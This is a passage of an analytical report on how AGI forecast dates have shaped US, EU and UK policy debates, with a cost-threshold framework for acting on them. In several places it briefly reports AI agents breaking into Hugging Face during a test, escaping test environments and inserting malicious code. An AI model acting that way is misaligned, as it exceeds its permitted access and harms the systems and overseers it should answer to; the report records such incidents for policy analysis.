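The usual reply to the objection is right that one year without AGI doesn't refute a 20% warning, but such a year is still some evidence against it. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year and a sceptic who gives it 2% are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gave a year without AGI an 80% chance and the sceptic gave it 98%, so after one such year the reader's confidence in the forecaster should drop from 50% to 45%. It should be 27% after five such years and 12% after ten, so a forecaster who has given the same warning for ten years deserves less patience than they did after one.

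Real audiences may not reason like this. One forum commenter expected most people to hear a 10% chance of disaster as either "it won't happen" or "it will". If so, those who heard "it will" will feel deceived when no disaster comes, even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance.

The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. That suggests people do stop heeding warnings after false alarms. In an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people deciding when to treat roads against ice made better choices when the advice included the probability of freezing. This is some reason to publish probabilities along with a date. The comparison is loose,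 though, because people get many weather warnings and can learn how far to trust them, while nobody has lived through a long series of AGI warnings with known results.

A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been exaggerated.

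The quiet new year was consistent with both views, so people had to look at other evidence. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems. Defenders answered that those countries relied less on computers, or used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The defenders' best evidence came from before the deadline, when programmers set test computers' clocks forward and some programs failed. Some repairs were clearly necessary, but that doesn't show that all $100 billion was well spent.

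If governments paused AI development in 2027 and no disaster followed, people would argue about whether the pause had prevented one, as they did about the Y2K repairs, but with less evidence. A pause that covered every leading laboratory would leave no unprepared country for comparison. Researchers also can't test next year's AI early, as programmers could test the year 2000 by setting a computer's clock forward. Before the pause, researchers could still record how much of a laboratory's work AI was doing and how well the laboratory's safety measures held up in tests. Both sides would then have some evidence besides the absence of a disaster.

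## How have American officials and legislators used or rejected the dates?

American officials and legislators have responded to predicted singularity dates in four ways. Some cite an early date as a reason to regulate, and others as a reason to race China. Some dismiss the dates as manipulation. Many say they don't know when superintelligence will come but ask for action anyway. Few seem to have chosen a policy because of a particular year.

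### Two hearings in 2025

The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 17 September, records an unusually direct discussion of when the singularity might come. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, began by saying that some experts expected AGI or the singularity within a few years, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. She didn't take a side, but said the future was "too important to leave up to chance" and that Congress should develop solutions "now before it is too late".

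Later Mace said that Elon Musk expected the singularity as early as 2026, and asked Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, how soon he expected it. Hammond called 2026 "pretty aggressive". He thought the singularity would happen this decade and leaned towards 2029, Kurzweil's old date for human-level AI. Mace had also heard people in the industry say 1,000 or 2,000 days from then, which would put it between June 2028 and March 2031.

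A few minutes later another Republican, John McGuire, told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026." Hammond had just rejected that year. McGuire probably misremembered, since Mace had mentioned 2026 in her question, but the mistake shows how easily someone else's date can be attributed to a forecaster. McGuire then asked the other two witnesses, who both expected the singularity later, and moved on to China and energy. When one of them, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, warned about the environmental effects of building too fast, McGuire replied that he wouldn't care about that and wanted to win. He would presumably have wanted more power stations whether the witnesses had said 2026 or 2040.

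The third witness, Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws, to give Congress time to write national rules. The date matters more to this request. If the pause had begun in 2025 and Hammond's date of 2029 was right, states would have been unable to enforce their own AI laws until 2035, six years after the singularity. Someone who expects the singularity in 2060 could see ten years as a short wait. But Fabrizio's main argument was that small firms can't keep track of a thousand different state bills, a problem they would have even without a singularity.

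Turner Lee was sceptical about AGI "for the foreseeable future" but still wanted independent audits, disclosure rules and human oversight. She cited voice-cloning scams against the elderly and algorithms that wrongly refuse people credit. Her case for audits doesn't depend on an early AGI date, although one would give her another reason for them.

Hammond came closest to arguing from a date. He said that self-improving AI was coming sooner than many people realised, and he wanted the government to monitor the most advanced systems in real time and tighten chip export controls. He also thought it plausible that the first superintelligent AI mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025. That date was at least eight months too early, since the best candidate for such a system is the OpenAI model that seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

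Hammond also relayed a forecast from Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark had testified that June to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that transformative AI could arrive as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The committee had met to discuss competition with China, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* recounts that several members were also alarmed about AI itself. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

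In the remarks Transformer quotes, no member mentions a year, although Clark had given them one in his testimony. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. Such a law would apply to AGI whenever somebody built it, so Krishnamoorthi didn't have to decide whether Clark was right. An early date would only have made it more urgent to pass the law and to define "aligned with human values", which nobody knows how to test for.

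### Racing

President Trump's case for racing China on AI doesn't include a date. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, quotes him telling technology executives in September 2026, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. His argument requires a rival and something worth winning, and he has mostly talked about winning economic growth. A president who thought AI would be only as important as oil could want to be first without expecting a singularity.

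His administration's decisions on chips also suggest it wasn't relying on an early date. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. That could be sensible if the competition will last for decades, but it would be a strange risk for someone who expects the race to end in 2027.

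In November 2026 members of both parties tried to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic and Hammond had argued for export controls partly because they thought powerful AI was close, but Lau and colleagues attribute the new push to a scandal over Nvidia's links with China and to criticism of how the administration had policed sales. A legislator could support the ban for those reasons without any view on when AGI will come.

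### Dismissing the dates

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, two White House advisers said events had refuted the early dates. David Sacks wrote on X that the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but that the leading models had stayed close together and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it had effectively been proved wrong.

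Sacks's observation has held up fairly well. The leading companies were still overtaking one another in late 2026, and Google DeepMind had largely caught up after falling far behind. But in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that kind, AI doesn't start improving itself rapidly until 2027, so the lack of a runaway leader in August 2025 was only weak evidence against it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at that time was the end of 2029.

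Krishnan's claim was right if by "imminent" he meant within a year, but if he meant within three years, nobody can say until August 2028. A disappointing model was a fair reason to expect slower progress, and in 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland did move their dates later. But most short-run forecasts from that period predicted slower progress than occurred, and METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. AGI in the strict sense still doesn't exist, so the early dates may yet turn out to be wrong, but Krishnan was too quick to say that they already had.

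The apparent failure of the early dates gave the advisers another argument for the administration's policy, but the policy probably didn't depend on it. The administration had published its AI Action Plan, which favours faster building and fewer rules, in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

By September 2026 the administration was criticizing the motives of people who warned about AI. Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could end humanity, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company. On 14 September Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and compared the idea to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his two impeachments. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". The same day he told a conference of investors and founders by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

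Trump gave no date and didn't discuss anyone else's. He rejected the danger altogether, so moving a forecast from 2027 to 2040 wouldn't have met his objection. In the post, linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, their leaders' willingness to accept them is some evidence that they are frightened. Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to protect itself from competitors. The same rules can't both protect Anthropic and bankrupt it, so at least one of the two men was wrong about their effect.

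Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the election season and with competition from open-source AI. Sacks also told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Paul Christiano, Alexandr Wang and Dario Amodei all published new warnings within four weeks after the midterms on 3 November. This counts against the election theory, because warnings meant to influence the vote should have died down afterward, but it doesn't count against the theory that the warnings help large companies at the expense of open-source ones.

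On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had promised to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump may have signed the accord without changing his mind, because a president who thinks an AI takeover is a fantasy may still worry about hacking, or may prefer a voluntary promise to a law. A company could also adopt these controls whether it expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2047.

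Vice-President Vance has been less dismissive. In 2025 he said that *AI 2027* had worried him. Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* quotes him as telling Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down," but also saying that the government has to "be prepared for everything". He didn't rely on an early date or rule one out.

### Acting on what has already happened

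Legislators who want new rules have found recent incidents more useful than predictions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, which Solender quotes, they wrote that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage computer infrastructure. They also wrote that Congress could not wait much longer, but did not cite a predicted date as the reason.

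An argument based on the break-in is easier to defend than a forecast, because nobody disputes that the break-in happened. The incident shows that existing AI can do damage and that OpenAI's precautions failed, which is a good reason to monitor AI companies. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is a year away, and a legislator who wants to ban superintelligence needs a further argument.

Coxon did give a date in his resignation message, writing that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Congress responded quickly. One House Democrat said that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Within a week, members had started a caucus on AI and small businesses and renewed their campaigns for older bills, including one that would require companies to build an off switch into their systems.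 The warnings clearly affected when legislators acted, but probably not what they proposed, because most of the bills already existed.

The alarm didn't produce a law before the elections either. Congress had returned from its summer break with little agreement on whether to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after election day. He doesn't seem to have thought the danger might arrive within six months, since that would have made the recess hard to justify.

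Many members of Congress had been worried for months without settling on a date. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act, "and then we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, the panellist Robert Atkinson replied that he didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room but that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research". Frost was using ten years as a figure of speech, and Atkinson's advice would be reasonable on a timeline of either ten or thirty years.

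The most important bipartisan negotiations of the autumn were in the Senate, where the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most advanced AI models. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

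Cruz said the bill concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. An AI could help somebody make a biological weapon without being superintelligent, so he could support the bill without believing in an early singularity. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, published by Semafor on 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote that senators might introduce it the following week. Nobody had published a text by 14 September. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring dated 18 November, doesn't include the bill among its frontier-model proposals, so senators had probably not introduced it by then.

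### After the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many may have been thinking of electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results give the new majority a reason to legislate on AI, but they don't show that voters believe any particular prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

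On 22 November, after Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari replied that "it can't wait until 2027". She was probably asking Congress to act before the new session began in January, though out of context her reply could look like a forecast. Common Dreams quotes her as wanting to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She had helped introduce a bill in September to do both, before Wang's post or METR's report, so the new warning made her more impatient but didn't change her policy. Her deadline was unrealistic because the outgoing Congress was still under Republican control.

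Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, also responded to Wang's post by repeating his existing demands. In early September he had become the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He was already quoting other people's warnings in March, in a draft bill prepared by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). Its findings include the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both describe what should happen before anyone builds more powerful AI, but the passages in the draft contain no prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

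On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", though the predictions he quoted had surprisingly long timescales for one. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within a few decades, and Musk's view that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years. The account of the speech doesn't mention Hinton's more urgent warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Sanders allowed that AI might turn out well without new laws but said he would "be rather safe than sorry".

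That reasoning can support a permanent ban for almost any predicted date, because the ban would still be in force whether superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2028 or 2048. It leaves out the harm a ban could do, such as delaying new medicines by years if it covered systems that would have been safe. Sanders also cited incidents, including disruptions to air travel, banking and email, but some of this evidence is disputed. In early November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said that an investigation into what seem to be the same outages found no cyberattack.

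The table shows the main proposals for advanced AI as the new Congress will inherit them. Its entries come from Crowell & Moring, Lau and colleagues, Solender and Stan, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; let the government suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan is rewriting it, and Obernolte has not accepted the changes |
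| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department has written safety rules | In committee in both houses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | Lieu plans to press for it in the new Congress |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal programme to assess AI systems | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
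| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | No text published by mid-September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (D) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned |

These provisions take effect based on what a system can do, how it was trained or whether an official judges it dangerous, not in a predicted year, so legislators who disagree about the date can vote for the same bill. But they can't avoid disagreeing about definitions. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the bill might ban some systems that companies were already using in 2026. The Standard describes the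 bill's definition in stricter-sounding terms, as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

The pause in the House version of that bill is broader, covering systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 had probably crossed by 2023, according to outside estimates. Companies couldn't train or modify such systems until the new department was fully staffed and had finished its rules. A person who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. How much the pause delayed companies would depend largely on how fast the government hired people, which has nothing to do with when superintelligence would arrive.

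Recent evidence may have influenced Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act more than any other proposal. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The change became public in the same month as METR's report on Anthropic, so a connection is plausible, but Lau and colleagues don't say that METR prompted it. If companies had to disclose how much of their research was done by AI, legislators would depend less on METR's access to one company.

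On 30 November, Amodei offered Congress his own outline, which included a possible requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress must ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. Neither proposal includes a deadline. The two disagree about whether anyone can build AI that powerful safely. Amodei thinks it is possible and wants more time to do it, while Casar wants all attempts banned.

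Any of these bills would face President Trump, who promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto". The Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, including independents who vote with them. If everyone voted and no Democrat defected, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting a bill past a filibuster would take four Republican senators. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He also said Democrats could try attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

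An early date could influence how Congress organizes its work more than which policies it favors. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that automated AI research is "time-sensitive" enough for Congress to create a special committee from both houses. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because they don't want to lose authority over the subject. If superintelligence is twenty years away, Congress has time for several committees to argue over who is in charge, but if Hinton is right that Congress has about a year, a few months of argument would use up much of that time.

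The new majority can investigate the companies even if Trump vetoes every bill. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to describe their security and report cases where AI acted against its designers' intentions. The committees could also subpoena internal forecasts. Critics have long suspected that the companies privately believe different dates from the ones they give in public, and the forecasts would be the best evidence yet of whether they do.

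## How have European governments and international bodies handled the dates?

In a speech about the EU budget on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU was negotiating its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Six months later, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the statement.

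### "Already next year"

In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen argued for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and it had committed 90% of the current budget from the start. She wanted more money free for events that nobody could foresee, and her examples were storms, floods and heatwaves as well as AI. She used her prediction about AI one year ahead to support her claim that it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which runs to 2034.

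Her argument depended only on expectations having changed a great deal during one budget period, so it would have worked just as well if the expected year had moved from 2050 to 2035. She could easily have defended that weaker claim, since by the end of 2024 Metaculus users already expected the first general AI system in about 2031.

The milestone was also vague, since approaching human reasoning could mean playing chess or being able to run a hospital. The comparison with 2050 may have mixed two different milestones. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task. If von der Leyen's 2050 came from a forecast of that kind, some of the apparent 24-year jump came from switching to an easier milestone.

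### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, published the scientists' open letter on 10 November 2025. The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine companies' claims about AI more carefully and get impartial scientific advice. The letter had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* notes that the signatories included computer scientists, psychologists and sociologists.

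ICCL had used a freedom of information request to find out where her prediction came from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) quotes the signatories dismissing these statements as marketing, driven by "profit-motive and ideology" and not by evidence or formal proof.

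Their complaint about the sources is strong, because all three men run companies that gain when people think AGI is near. The men's public dates didn't clearly support hers either. Anthropic's date of late 2026 or early 2027 was close to "next year", but Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence pointed to the 2030s. An official who had asked independent forecasters would have heard later dates, since even Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028.

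The signatories had a weaker case for calling the statement inaccurate. The year in question hadn't begun in November 2025, and a chief executive's financial interest doesn't make a prediction false. Nobody can formally prove a forecast, so requiring proof would also have ruled out forecasts from the scientists who expected slow progress.

The Commission didn't retract the statement, but its spokesperson abandoned most of it. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The spokesperson also said planning had to stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios. Although this is a fair summary of the budget argument, it is a poor account of the disputed sentence, in which von der Leyen said "we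 expect" and named a year.

Some coverage overstated her claim. MLex's summary changed "approach" human reasoning to "reach" it, and Combs described her remark as being about superintelligence, which she hadn't mentioned. The Commission could therefore truthfully deny that she had predicted human-level AI, although the word "approach" didn't make clear how close she meant.

By December 2026 both sides could claim some support from events. AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and most people who made short-run forecasts in 2025 had expected slower progress. Von der Leyen's prediction looks about right if she meant that AI would reason about mathematics as well as human experts, but wrong if she meant AGI, because AI that can do everything a person can do still doesn't exist. The scientists' objection to her sources doesn't depend on the outcome, because relying on three interested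 parties is a bad way to advise a government even if the resulting guess is good.

### Did the date change any spending?

Kris Shrishak of ICCL and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who both supported the letter, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such predictions were already costing money. They pointed to the Commission's AI Continent plan, in which the Commission says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cited the Commission's AI tool for its staff, which costs about €7 million over three years, and its plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024.

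Most of these costs have little to do with an early date. An office chatbot is worth €7 million if it saves staff enough time, whether AGI arrives in 2026 or 2060. Shrishak and Birhane also mention nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services, but it made those payments from 2020 to 2024, before the speech. The data-centre plan is their best example, because a government that expects a leap towards AGI has more reason to build quickly. Even so, companies also need data centres for ordinary computing, and the Commission could have wanted more of them just to reduce dependence on American ones.

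The Commission also had trouble with evidence on subjects other than AGI. Science|Business found that the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had claimed that AI boosted patents, and that an article the Commission cited in her defence didn't mention AI's effect on patents. RTÉ reported a complaint by ICCL that the Commission had answered a request for documents with at least one link generated by ChatGPT. Careless sourcing seems a more likely explanation for all this than a plan to exaggerate how soon AGI would come.

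### The same chief executives, a different policy

Von der Leyen again relied on the words of AI company heads in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, this time to support slowing down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, says she backed a "pause", but in the passages it quotes she spoke of slowing down and pacing.

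Von der Leyen had somewhat better evidence in 2026, because a slowdown could cost these executives money. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she also cited AI agents that had escaped from their test environments or inserted malicious code, and warned that adversaries would "soon" have models capable of hacking on a new scale. The quoted passages give no more specific date.

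She made modest promises: to invite the leading laboratories to a discussion, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, verification, early warning and security. In the same speech she called for more computing power in Europe and wider use of AI in factories, hospitals and farming. A government can consistently want slower progress at the frontier and faster use of existing systems. But Europe has limited power over progress at the frontier because most of the leading developers are elsewhere, as sceptical members of the Parliament pointed out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Agreeing on a date for superintelligence wouldn't give the EU more power over those developers.

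The Commission had reacted to a particular model earlier that year. After a meeting of finance ministers on 4 May, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that officials had met Anthropic about the cyber capabilities and risks of a model then in preview. Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* reports that they also discussed whether European companies, especially banks, could get access to tests of their defences. A bank that may already be vulnerable to attack could use such a test whatever it believes about 2030.

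According to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026), von der Leyen also said in a video message to the Adopt AI Summit that the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt, not the technology. This suggests a slower transition, and people who expect AI's effects to take decades say much the same, though she could still believe in fast technical progress.

### Peter Kyle's Parliament

In Britain, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, suggested in 2025 that AGI might be close by the end of the Parliament, which can run until July 2029 at the latest. Politicians seldom choose a date when voters could still hold their government responsible. But Kyle left the post that September. An MP reminded his successor, Liz Kendall, at her first question session that Kyle had warned about losing control of AGI, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*.

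The policies that accompanied his remarks were mostly about using AI. He told PoliticsHome that he would be personally accountable if AI tools made mistakes in public services (*Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak*, 2025). In his Mansion House speech on 3 September, he promised a country where AI would benefit every community (*Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*). He thought Britain could overtake its rivals by using AI to cut red tape and speed up approvals, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Meanwhile, critics complained that Labour hadn't delivered the binding AI rules it had promised.

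If Kyle's date was right, the lack of AI rules mattered more than the red tape. A government that expects AGI by 2029 and fears losing control of it has perhaps three years to draft a law, pass it and hire people who can enforce it. Kyle may have thought that Britain couldn't control American laboratories anyway, or that it would need a strong AI industry to influence them. But nothing in the programme he presented at Mansion House depended on AGI arriving within four years.

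### A report without a year

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The report gave no single date for AGI. It listed three possibilities for progress by 2030. Progress might slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy ran short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Advisers comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in and can describe disagreements between experts instead of settling them. That makes agreement much easier, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects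 a plateau can both accept that the other's future is possible.

Officials can use a range this wide to justify almost any policy. A safety measure that is justified if rapid acceleration has a 20% chance may not be justified at 2%. Both probabilities fit the same three-way range, so an official who reads only that acceleration is "plausible" still doesn't know whether to act. Nobody can score the range for accuracy afterwards either, because every likely outcome falls inside it.

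Adding probabilities would help the official, but 100 experts would probably not agree on them, and an average could hide how far apart they were. Publishing each expert's probabilities without names would show the disagreement and let people check the forecasts later.

### The climate rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly used nearly the same words when it created a scientific panel on AI and asked it for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

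Climate scientists can still give dates under this rule. In 2018 the IPCC found that limiting warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. The IPCC calculated this deadline from a goal, and a government that rejects the goal can still accept the calculation. AI experts could similarly estimate how early a country must start training auditors to have them in place before AI automates its own research.

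They would find it much harder, though. Climate scientists know roughly how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, while AI researchers have no comparable rule for how much progress each additional chip will produce. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but much of the best evidence about AI progress is inside a few companies. Governments agreed on temperature goals in Paris in 2015, but they have no such goal for AI from which to calculate a deadline. The IPCC also takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, whereas the AI Futures Project moved its dates by more than a year between winter and spring in 2026.

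Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later. The AI report's writers, by contrast, keep control of their text, so governments can't weaken its warnings but can ignore the report more easily.

Climate science also shows the harm caution can do. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists didn't understand them well enough. The IPCC disclosed this in the report, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have missed it. That year the climate scientist James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" was keeping his colleagues from warning about how far the sea might rise. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range and added separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100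 couldn't be ruled out if emissions were very high. An engineer designing a sea wall can use both statements, even though nobody knows how likely a two-metre rise is.

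## How much should a policy depend on a date?

An engineer planning a sea wall wants to know how likely a flood is before paying for another metre of concrete. A government can treat a predicted AI date the same way. What it most needs from the forecaster is the chance, *p*, that the event will come before a policy adopted later could take effect. If *B* is the loss the government would avoid in that case by acting now, and *c* is the cost of acting now, then it should act now if

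*p* × *B* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *B* shows that *p* has to be above *c*/*B*, which is the threshold.

### Cheap and expensive measures

Suppose *B* is 50, in invented units. A measure that costs 1 is worth taking if *p* is above 2%, but one that costs 20 only if *p* is above 40%. One forecaster puts *p* at 5% and another puts it at 50%. The first expects either measure to save 2.5, and the second expects it to save 25. Both should therefore support the cheap measure, but only the second should support the expensive one. If nobody is proposing the expensive one, they have no practical reason to argue about the date.

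*B* is the damage that acting now would prevent, not the total damage from the disaster, so an audit that catches one dangerous model in ten has a *B* of about a tenth of the damage. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use a small risk of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending. For example, if *B* were a million, a measure costing 20 would be worth taking at a probability of 0.002%, but someone making this argument would still have to show that the measure would work.

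Acting too early can also do harm, which belongs in *c*. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear and start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development, limits on AI tools used for defence, and research that nobody pursues because of the rules. If such harms add 5 to *c* for the cheap measure, its threshold rises from 2% to 12%, and the forecaster at 5% should now oppose it. Nobody can count the research that never happened, so this harm is easy to forget or exaggerate.

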